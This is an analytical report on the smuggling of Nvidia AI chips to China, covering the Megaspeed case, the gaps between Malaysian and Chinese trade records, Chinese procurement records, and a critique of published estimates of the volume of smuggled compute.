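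His relationship with her created a conflict of interest, since colleagues who knew of it might have hesitated to challenge a customer she ran. If Teter imposed the block without consulting him, as Huang testified, that counts in Nvidia's favour. US suspicions about her ties to Chinese intelligence are unproven, and China has denied the espionage claims. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, and its police found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the server declarations.

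Megaspeed still imported GB300s in November 2025, five months after the block. Nvidia says Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed, but repairs could hardly account for $787 million worth of chips in a month. Megaspeed may have ordered the chips before June, or it may have bought them from a server maker that did not apply Nvidia's block.

A third possibility is that sellers did not recognise the buyer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang did not know whether Megaspeed had any subsidiaries, and NPR reported that he told the Senate Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible "affiliates" from media reports. Commerce added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including Megaspeed, to the Entity List in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Four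 of the seven, including Speedmatrix and Swiftdata, do not have "Megaspeed" in their names.

If associated companies bought chips under such names, a server maker that checked orders against Nvidia's list might have found no match. This could also explain why Nvidia's count of partner sales was too low and why two data centre operators did not think they were holding Megaspeed's machines. The explanation is untested, but invoices and leases would quickly show whether it is correct.

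Nvidia also gave its partners a confusing signal by endorsing Megaspeed while refusing to supply it. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, a designation that Grunewald describes as a public stamp of approval. A landlord or server maker that looked Megaspeed up would have seen that endorsement.

### Who warned whom

Nvidia's claim that it never received a formal warning about Megaspeed is correct with respect to the Entity List. Commerce added Megaspeed to the list on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia blocked the company (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Even then, Commerce cited only a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny points out that Commerce does not say in the rule that any diversion occurred.

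In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government had said no. If the official who answered had the authority to do so, Commerce would struggle to blame Nvidia for sales it made afterwards. But Nvidia had already imposed its block in June 2025, five months before it made that statement, so the government's answer helps to explain its sales to Megaspeed only if Nvidia asked before the block.

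Nvidia knew informally about Commerce's investigation of Megaspeed before some members of Congress did. When a letter from Senator Cotton's office asked Commerce in October 2025 to investigate Megaspeed and its "suspicious ownership", Huang had already known about the investigation for months.

Commerce did not send a formal letter, possibly because a supplier that suddenly stops deliveries can alert a suspect, who may then move goods or destroy records. But shipments continue while investigators wait, and Megaspeed was buying thousands of chips.

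Gioino reports that members of both parties now want to know what Commerce told Nvidia. The list of "is informed" letters that Scott has requested may not show everything, because it begins on 1 January 2025 and Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. A letter from 2024 would not be on the list, though it should be among the Megaspeed records that Scott has ordered the department to preserve.

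It is also unclear whether Nvidia warned the government about the unopened boxes, which Commerce investigators would have wanted to know about. Huang told the Senate that he could not immediately confirm whether Nvidia had reported the boxes and promised to find out, according to The News International.

Nvidia could reach the right officials at BIS. Stanciuc reports that in late summer 2025 Teter called Kessler at the bureau to ask whether it had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Singapore's ministry mentions only that police had impounded her passport. Notes of that call, if either man kept any, might show whether Teter also told Kessler about the boxes.

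## What trade data and Chinese sales records show

When goods cross a border lawfully, the exporting country's customs office records them leaving and the importing country's records them arriving. Economists call these paired records mirror trade data and look for gaps between them. Singapore's police sought similar evidence when they asked destination countries for records of Megaspeed's servers. A smuggler has good reason to lie to the exporting country's customs office but much less reason to lie to China's, because China does not enforce US export controls and, as Epoch AI notes, selling restricted chips is legal there. For the same reason, Chinese resellers advertise the chips and Chinese universities publish contracts to buy them.

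None of these records comes from US prosecutors. They make it likely that the trade in diverted chips is worth billions of dollars, but they don't establish its size, because lawful trade may explain some of the numbers and the same server can be counted in several of them.

### The gap in Malaysia's server trade

In September 2026, Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China:

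$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

If the whole gap were smuggling, it would be about three and a half times the $890 million that prosecutors allege reached China in the criminal cases. Juniewicz says only that the gap is "consistent with" smuggling, which is appropriate because a gap in customs records doesn't directly measure smuggled goods.

Two countries' customs records of the same trade rarely match exactly. From 2010 to 2019, US figures for imports from China were on average about 14% higher than China's figures for exports to the United States, according to CFR's *China's Customs BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*. China's figure for server imports from Malaysia is more than six times Malaysia's figure for server exports to China. Records for a single product will vary more than those for all trade between two large economies, but freight charges and late arrivals could not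 produce a difference that big.

A difference in bookkeeping could explain a gap between the imports China records from a country and the exports that country records to China, even if nobody has lied. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that China records the country where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it is sending them. Suppose a factory in Malaysia builds a server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, while China records an import from Malaysia.

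Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. They attribute the mismatch to this difference in recording. The ratio between two countries' figures is therefore weak evidence of smuggling until someone has traced the goods that went through third countries.

The same rule can also hide smuggling. If a server made in Taiwan is illegally diverted to China through Malaysia, Chinese customs should record it as Taiwanese, so it would not count toward Malaysia's $3.8 billion. The $3.2 billion could therefore overstate or understate smuggling through Malaysia.

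Some of the servers may have been lawful. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between the chip's launch in 2024 and its restriction in April 2025. If Malaysian factories had built a fifth of those H20s into servers and sold them through Hong Kong, those servers would more than account for the gap, but there is no public evidence that they did. A month-by-month breakdown would help test this, because a gap made up of lawful H20s should have shrunk sharply after April 2025.

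Customs product codes also don't isolate servers that contain controlled chips. The broad heading for computers covers laptops as well as AI servers. Juniewicz's figures are for servers, which excludes most of the laptops, but many servers contain no controlled chip.

### Mislabelled servers and high prices

Malaysian customs officers have caught exporters declaring AI servers as components, the kind of false declaration that the smuggling explanation requires. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The exporter had declared them as "computer components" for re-export within Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case in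 October, in which the servers were declared as "electric components". If such a shipment reached China and the importer declared it honestly, China's records would show a server import that was missing from Malaysia's export records.

Two seizures don't establish that mislabelling was common, and both came after the period Juniewicz studied. Officials didn't name the final destination in either case. The October servers also came from another Asian country, so China might not have counted them as Malaysian. But since 2025 Malaysia has required permits to ship US AI chips, which gives exporters an extra reason to mislabel servers.

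Prices are the best answer so far to the objection about product codes, because they help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues calculated an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per server for those recorded from Malaysia and Indonesia. Ordinary servers cost far less, and a server with Nvidia's B300 chips lists at just over $500,000 in the United States. Since the average includes some cheap machines, a large share of the rest must have been AI servers.

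It applies mainly to 2026, however, because the average price rose sharply that year. It doesn't show what was in the servers that China imported in 2024. For 2026, Nanos and colleagues put the trade at a minimum of about $11 billion, more than three times the Malaysian gap for the previous two years combined.

Lawful sales of the H200, which began in 2026, could explain only a little of that. An H200 server built in Malaysia and exported under a US licence would still count as Malaysian in China's records. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland lawfully, and at $30,000 each they would be worth $1.2 billion.

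The $11 billion figure still warrants caution because SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind it and the customs code includes unrestricted servers. Nanos and colleagues call the public trade statistics "infallible", which is too strong, because customs offices mostly record what traders tell them. They also believe that more chips reach China by re-export from the United States than by any other route, but they share the details only with subscribers. If they are right, even a fully accurate study of shipments through Malaysia would miss most of the trade.

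The surge in Malaysia's own imports, which Warren and Banks cited as a warning sign, is much weaker evidence. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That month's exports equal more than half of the two-year gap. Malaysia was building data centres, and buyers were rushing to get orders in before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. Most of those machines could have stayed in Malaysia even if smuggling explained the whole gap.

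### What Chinese institutions say they bought

Contracts published in China show purchases of individual chips more directly than trade data do. A C4ADS study of 9 September 2026 found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The contracts ran from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, according to C4ADS's earlier fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's goods.

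The 56 chips that C4ADS counted would fill seven ordinary AI servers. The count is almost useless as a measure of the trade, and C4ADS does not present it as one. It covers six and a half months and includes only chips that the documents named. Private companies probably buy far more chips than universities do, but they have no duty to publish their purchases. C4ADS concludes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume, which seems right.

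The contracts are also weaker proof of smuggling than they look. One example in the C4ADS fact sheet is a contract for four A100s at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute. The A100 was lawful in China until October 2022, so those four may have been old stock. Another, from Shanghai Maritime University, is a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards that nobody had yet won. A tender shows that a buyer expects to find the chips, not that they arrived.

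Other researchers have found similar purchases by the Chinese military. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many of the records named Nvidia products and appeared on official military procurement channels. Costello found that US controls had caused friction and shortages but had not ended the military's access to the chips.

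More recent purchases involve newer chips. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist. Eight days after that report, CNN found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them within the past few months, as quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). The university AsiaOne described may well be one of CNN's six.

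Some of the H200s may have entered China lawfully. If a permitted buyer then resold them to a blacklisted university, that would be diversion but not smuggling. The purchase would suggest a weakness in the licensing system, but it would not be evidence about Malaysia's role.

C4ADS also searched trade records for shipments that named restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in all. That is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap, which is not surprising, since the search misses traders who avoid naming restricted chips on customs forms.

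### A billion dollars in three months

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls, the largest figure from inside the Chinese market. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The newspaper also published pictures of boxed server racks, some with Super Micro and Asus logos, that sellers were advertising on Chinese social media. Both companies denied knowing how their products reached China, and the newspaper did not accuse them of involvement.

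Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that 55% were B200s. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of the sales, so the total depends heavily on whether the newspaper understood that company's business correctly.

Nvidia repeated Huang's Taipei claim of "no evidence" in its reply to the Financial Times and called data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". In Engadget's account of the reply, Nvidia does not challenge any particular contract, and buyers could have spent $1 billion even if the investment was a poor one.

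Contracts are better evidence than advertisements, but they can fall through, and brokers may sign them before finding the goods. The newspaper's figure is a credible order-of-magnitude estimate for a busy quarter. Multiplying it by four would not give a reliable annual rate, because the H20 restriction had just cut off a legal alternative and pushed up demand.

### Counting sellers in 2024

Earlier reporters counted sellers rather than chips. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and contacted 25 of them. Many had dozens of chips a month. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and interviewed people at 11, as Epoch AI recounts. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

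That range is so wide that the number of chips can't be estimated well from the number of sellers. The two newspapers also probably found many of the same shops, so their counts can't be added together. A year before Huang's denial, though, they showed that a buyer in China could find a seller without much trouble.

That August, The Information described one of the larger deals, in which a broker who called himself William handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. According to an account quoted by Epoch AI, the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to ensure that the equipment was properly installed. If that account is accurate, Nvidia had direct contact with the installation for at least one suspect order. The inspection would not necessarily have revealed who owned the servers, but the inspection report would be worth examining.

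In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tried to measure the sellers' stock. A search of three Chinese marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. Across all the listings, those averages implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024.

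CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". If ten brokers advertise the same 1,200 chips, the search counts 12,000. Brokers may also list chips they only hope to obtain. But the search missed chips that had already sold or that sellers offered privately.

Companies have continued to offer restricted chips openly despite the prosecutions since then. In November 2026 WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* described companies that advertise them on their websites and in catalogues. Several Chinese companies also claimed to resell the chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one said it had obtained them from Malaysia. Some of the chips on offer may therefore never be used in China.

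### Which figures overlap

A server could leave Malaysia under a false label, pass through a reseller in Shenzhen and end up in a university laboratory. Customs records, a journalist's sales total and a procurement contract would then all include it. These sources can corroborate one another as evidence that the trade exists, but adding their figures would count some chips two or three times.

| Evidence | Period | Figure | May include the same chips as |
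|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian trade gap | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion | The Earthmade and Hao Global cases, Megaspeed, grey-market sales |
| C4ADS's shipments | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million | The Malaysian trade gap |
| C4ADS's university purchases | July 2025 – January 2026 | 56 chips | Grey-market sales |
| Financial Times | About April–July 2025 | More than $1 billion | The Super Micro case, the Malaysian trade gap |
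| CNAS's listings | December 2024 | About 100,000 H100s in stock | Stock of the sellers that the newspapers found |

Customs data and sales contracts come from different people and could be wrong for different reasons, so the Malaysian gap and the Financial Times report are largely independent evidence. Other sources overlap more. Juniewicz and the SemiAnalysis team both depend on Chinese customs returns. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for a New York Times investigation of banned chips, so agreement between C4ADS and the Times is weaker evidence than it seems. CNAS drew on six news outlets for much of its case, and only its search of listings was new. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) also used export data on two of the routes C4ADS examined, and may cover some of the same shipments.

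The overlap between the Financial Times report and the $510 million in the Super Micro case could be very large. According to Epoch AI, the newspaper named Super Micro repeatedly as a maker of popular black-market servers, especially those that Gate of the Era sold. The two sums also use different prices. Prosecutors value the servers at what the front company paid, while the Financial Times figure reflects resale prices in China, which Epoch AI says could be 1.5 to 2 times as high:

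- At 1.5 times: $510 million × 1.5 = $765 million
- At twice: $510 million × 2 = $1.02 billion

The servers in one indictment could account for anywhere from very little to all of the billion dollars the newspaper reported. The share could be small because the newspaper also mentioned Dell and Asus machines, and many small smugglers were operating. Serial numbers from the sales contracts would show how many servers are in both the indictment and the newspaper's total.

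## How analysts estimate the total

Analysts can't get a total by adding up the records, because the same server can appear in several of them. Instead, they have built models that start from known cases and sales and allow for those nobody has found. In the most detailed of these, Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. It was 90% confident that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Even the low end would be a large trade. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected.

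Epoch AI made two estimates and averaged them. One is based on chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain outside China, and the other on the dealers who sell them inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then reach a buyer, so the two methods should give roughly the same answer. Neither includes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

Both are Monte Carlo simulations. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, works out the total, and repeats this many times. Half of the simulated totals are above the median and half are below.

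### Chips that left the supply chain

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and news reports. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), that were allegedly diverted or are missing. Epoch AI left out shipments known to have failed.

Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. In each run of the simulation, the Super Micro case contributes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Megaspeed contributes between zero and 50,000 chips. The simulation then applies a further discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 20%. Finally, it divides the remainder by the detection rate, which has a median of about 25%, so each remaining chip counts as roughly four.

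The result is a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Working backwards gives a rough idea of how many observed arrivals lie behind it:

530,000 × 0.25 ≈ 130,000

That is less than half of the 282,000 alleged, so the discounts are substantial. The same 130,000 gives very different totals at other detection rates:

| Detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
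| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

These figures are an illustration, not Epoch AI's own results, because combining the medians of a simulation's inputs does not usually give the median of its output. But they show why better evidence about the known cases would only partly narrow the range. Even if investigators established that exactly 130,000 H100e had arrived in those cases, the total could be anywhere from 165,000 to 1.3 million.

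Epoch AI gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Using 60% instead of 80% raises the low end of the illustrated total from 165,000 to 220,000 and leaves the high end unchanged.

### Where the 25% comes from

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI based its figure partly on research into other offences, which put detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. The cases partly support this, since the defendants allegedly relied much more on front companies and false paperwork than on hidden compartments.

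It also argues that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment. Customs officers get one chance to stop a consignment, but investigators who catch a repeat offender can find earlier shipments in years of invoices. The Super Micro indictment, for example, covers sales that began long before the charges. This is a good reason to choose a detection rate higher than the share of goods that officers seize at a border.

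The comparison with tax is still loose. A tax authority has a return from nearly every taxpayer and can audit a random sample to estimate how much it normally misses. BIS has no complete list of where the chips are supposed to be, so it cannot check a random sample of them.

Evidence on enforcement suggests that the rate could be well below 25%. CNAS reported in June 2025 that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and that BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff in May 2024. CNAS put the bureau's 2024 enforcement budget at $55 million and smugglers' likely profits from three reported deals at $140 million. Researchers who traced Western chips in Russian weapons could examine equipment captured by Ukrainian soldiers, but no one is collecting servers in China for researchers to examine.

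AI chips are easier to trace than most contraband. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that smugglers want, each chip has a serial number, and a large installation needs a building and a lot of electricity. Several newspapers have also investigated the trade. This evidence isn't enough to calculate a percentage, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't confidently choose between 10% and 80%.

Applying a single detection rate to every case may also be wrong. A scheme worth $2.5 billion involves many more people and documents than a dealer with a few dozen chips, so investigators are probably more likely to find it. If they have already found most of the big schemes, multiplying those by four would overstate the total.

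To see how much this could matter, take the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the two largest cases. Super Micro then contributes about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed about 55,000, while the ten others add about 30,000 at face value. After a 20% discount for inaccurate reporting, suppose that investigators detect 80% of the trade in large schemes but only 10% of the trade in small ones:

- Large schemes: 161,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 161,000
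- Small schemes: 30,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 240,000
- Total: about 400,000

With a uniform 25%, the same inputs give about 610,000, somewhat above the simulated median. Treating large and small cases differently cuts the estimate by about a third, though the lower figure is still inside the published interval.

Analysts also have to update the detection rate as investigators uncover more smuggling. The Earthmade case became public six months after the estimate but concerns earlier exports. If an analyst added its $300 million to the list and kept the rate at 25%, the estimated total would rise by around four times that amount, before discounts. But Earthmade may be one of the hidden schemes that the 25% was meant to allow for. If so, the analyst should raise the detection rate and leave the total roughly where it was. Otherwise every successful prosecution would raise the estimate, even if it exposed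 smuggling that the estimate already covered.

### Two cases supply most of the list

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total:

(141,000 + 111,000) ÷ 282,000 ≈ 89%

Heavy reliance on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases is the most serious weakness of the diversion estimate, because neither case's figure is limited to chips that prosecutors say reached China. The Super Micro figure of 141,000 H100 equivalents covers all $2.5 billion worth of servers in the case, not just the $510 million worth that prosecutors say reached China. No prosecutor has alleged that any of Megaspeed's missing chips arrived there.

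Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls by two-fifths:

282,000 − 111,000 = 171,000

The effect on the final estimate is smaller, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China. With the same midpoints as before, Megaspeed accounts for about 29% of the discounted arrivals. Removing Megaspeed would lower the diversion median from 530,000 to roughly 375,000. If Nvidia has found substantially all of the missing chips, as it says, the lower figure is the better estimate.

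A stricter sceptic might also count only $510 million from the Super Micro case, or about 29,000 H100e. Adding the ten smaller cases brings the detected total to 59,000, and scaling the median estimate down in proportion gives about 160,000. However, this calculation counts detected chips narrowly but uses a detection rate chosen for a broader count. Chips that prosecutors expressly say went to China are a smaller share of the whole trade, perhaps well under 25%, and using a lower rate would raise the estimate again.

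The sceptic's figure is therefore too low as a best estimate, but it makes one of Epoch AI's statements look too strong. Epoch AI says the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000, although the 90% interval for its own diversion estimate goes down to 180,000.

### Chips on sale in China

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then increased the result to allow for chips that buyers bring in without a dealer. This estimate doesn't depend on either case.

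Epoch AI took its main ranges for 2024 from the earlier CNAS model. Newspaper reports and CNAS's search of online marketplaces each pointed to about 70 chip sellers. CNAS assumed that the true number could be half or double that, because some sellers run several storefronts or have nothing to sell, while others never advertise. This gave a 90% interval of 38 to 150. For 2025, when fewer reporters were counting sellers, Epoch AI widened the interval to between 20 and 200.

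The range for sales per dealer is much wider, from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, Epoch AI allowed for even larger dealers to include resellers as big as Gate of the Era. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. It chose a high share because dealers can sell openly in China and every known diversion case involved middlemen.

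A rough calculation for 2024 shows how the parts fit together. The middle of the range for sellers is about 75. The middle of the range for sales, in the sense that it is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top, is about 1,600 chips:

75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

Most of that total comes from large dealers whom reporters may never have met. The news reports CNAS compiled gave an average of about 200 chips per seller a year, the bottom of the range it used in its estimate. At that average, the calculation gives about 18,000 chips, an eighth of that total.

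CNAS went higher because some reported deals were far bigger than a typical dealer's annual sales. They included single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a dealer selling 200 chips a year would need 24 years to sell 4,800. A few big dealers can handle most of the volume in such a market, and a survey of ordinary dealers will miss it. But CNAS acknowledges that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which makes those deals a poor guide to the typical dealer.

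Dealers may also buy from one another. CNAS notes that most sellers journalists interviewed worked with multiple distributors. If one dealer sells a server to another, who sells it to a laboratory, multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer counts that server twice. The total will be too high unless the range for sales per dealer is low enough to compensate.

For 2024 and 2025 together, the median resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper bound is high because some simulation runs combine many dealers with very large sales.

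### How the two estimates become one

| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate because it rests on indictments that specify quantities. Yet the combined median is closer to the resale estimate, because the simulation averages one draw from each side and both sides have a few very high results. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two sides have equal weight and one run draws 180,000 for diversion and 2.3 million for resale. The average is then 1.24 million, far above either median. A very low draw can't lower the average nearly as much, since no total can fall below zero.

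Averaging also makes the combined interval narrower than either original, because when the diversion estimate comes out too high in one run and the resale estimate too low, the errors partly cancel. The narrower interval makes sense if both methods are sound and go wrong for unrelated reasons, but is less justified if one of them is simply mistaken, for instance because the detection rate is nothing like the one for tax evasion.

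Epoch AI corrected for a similar problem within the resale model. It divided 2025 into periods before, during and after the H20 restriction, and found that sampling each period's estimate independently made the annual range artificially narrow, so it made the estimates rise and fall together. It did not apply a similar correction when it combined the two sides.

A more cautious method would pick one of the two models at random for each run. The median of 660,000 would hardly change, falling somewhere between 530,000 and 700,000. But the bottom of the interval would drop from 290,000 to between 180,000 and 230,000, and the top would be between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. The lower bound, which people may be tempted to quote as a minimum, is therefore more sensitive to the blending method than the median is.

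Trade data offer a partial check from outside the model. The estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, which would be worth about $14 billion at $30,000 each. Juniewicz, who also wrote the April report, later found a gap of $3.2 billion in Malaysia's server trade for the same two years, less than a quarter of that value. Other routes could account for the rest, and some goods that passed through Malaysia would not appear in the gap. Still, if the median estimate is right, most of the trade does not appear in those records.

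### Other estimates share the same inputs

Two other published estimates are lower, but not dramatically so:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (June 2025) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000–800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI (April 2026) | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million H100e |

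Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the CNAS paper, modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers, which is the calculation of sellers times sales that Epoch AI later adopted. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts. Grunewald and Fist assumed that there might be one to ten such fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting between 40% and 99% of them. The low and high ends of those assumptions are very far apart:

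- Low: 1 × 10,000 × 0.40 = 4,000 chips
- High: 10 × 100,000 × 0.99 = 990,000 chips

The two cases that dominate Epoch AI's list each involve a single company buying servers in bulk, and one of those companies, Megaspeed, runs a cloud business. CNAS put the chance that smugglers were using cloud fronts on this scale in 2024 at only about 20%. If either case is what US officials suspect, CNAS gave too little weight to large buyers.

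If their later estimate is right, the same two analysts' earlier forecast was far too low. In October 2023 they forecast a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. Their later median estimate for that year was 11 times as high. New reporting explains the revision, but its size shows how heavily such models depend on what journalists have recently uncovered. CNAS describes its result as an extrapolation from reported cases, meant to help officials set priorities until better data exist.

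ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, had the same experience. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria first put the median for 2025 at 240,000 H100e. After prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges he raised the lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000. One indictment had added 30% to the estimate. (Epoch AI dates Zakaria's work to April 2025, which must be a slip, since the charges came in March 2026.)

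ChinaTalk did not make its own estimate for 2024. It took the 140,000 chips from CNAS and counted each as one H100e, then added its figure for 2025:

140,000 + 312,000 = 452,000

Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to only 103,000 H100 equivalents, because about a third of the chips in that estimate were older A100s. By the same conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be closer to 415,000. Epoch AI's total is higher mostly because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix of chips. Its estimate includes 23% more chips than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined, but 47% more computing power, because Epoch AI counts about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 as Blackwells.

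Epoch AI notes that each median falls well within the other estimates' intervals. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because they share sources. All three use the CNAS model for 2024 in some form, and the two later ones both draw on the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times report of $1 billion in sales. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria also gave feedback on Epoch AI's report. If journalists overestimated the number of active dealers in 2024, all three estimates are too high.

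ChinaTalk found more independent support for its estimate of all the computing power available to China, about 2.8 million H100e. A colleague reached nearly the same figure by estimating how much China would need to train and run its models. But this comparison is far too rough to test the estimate of smuggled chips. They make up only about a sixth of the total, so halving their number would lower it by only 8%.

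Grunewald has also made a forecast for 2026, in which smuggling plays a much smaller part. He expected China to acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Lawful H200 imports would supply about 60% of it and Huawei's Ascend chips about 25%. The remaining 15% would consist of smuggled chips and of Ascends that proxies had illegally had made abroad. A B300 is worth roughly 2.5 H100s, so the smuggled part could be at most:

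320,000 × 0.15 × 2.5 = 120,000 H100e

That would be a quarter of Epoch AI's median for 2025. It is plausible that a Chinese company that can buy H200s lawfully has less need of a smuggler. But the forecast implies about 480,000 lawful H200 imports over the year, and Grunewald more recently estimated that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland. The forecast is therefore poor evidence that smuggling has declined. Tougher enforcement may have reduced smuggling anyway, but Chinese buyers still have a strong reason to look for other sources.

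### A few percent of the world, a third of China

People who agree on the 660,000 can still disagree about whether it is a lot. Epoch AI describes it as roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. Both are correct:

- World: 660,000 ÷ 20 million ≈ 3%
- China: 660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1.2 million) ≈ 35%

The 1.2 million is approximately what China had bought lawfully or made itself by the end of 2025. China's stock is so small by world standards that an amount Google would hardly notice makes a large difference there. Other comparisons give other impressions:

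| Comparison at the end of 2025 | Size (H100e) | Smuggled chips as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | About 20 million | 3% |
| Google's stock | About 5 million | 13% |
| xAI's two main data centres | About 550,000 | 120% |
| Nvidia chips that China obtained officially | About 400,000 | 165% |

The sizes of these stocks are also estimates. They come from Epoch AI, which tracks who owns the world's AI chips. In April 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100e (Epoch AI, 2026). Although the error was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China, correcting it makes almost no difference to the 3%.

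Someone who wants the trade to look small will compare it with the world's total AI computing power. That is the right comparison for some questions, such as whether smuggling could bring China level with the United States. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Adding 660,000 H100e would raise that to around 9%, still far below the American companies' share.

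Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a later study based on customs records, reached a similar result. In October 2026, it put China's share of all AI computing power since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China. The difference between 5% and 10% does not measure smuggling, because the two studies cover different periods and manufacturers, but it is consistent with smuggling on the scale of the April estimate.

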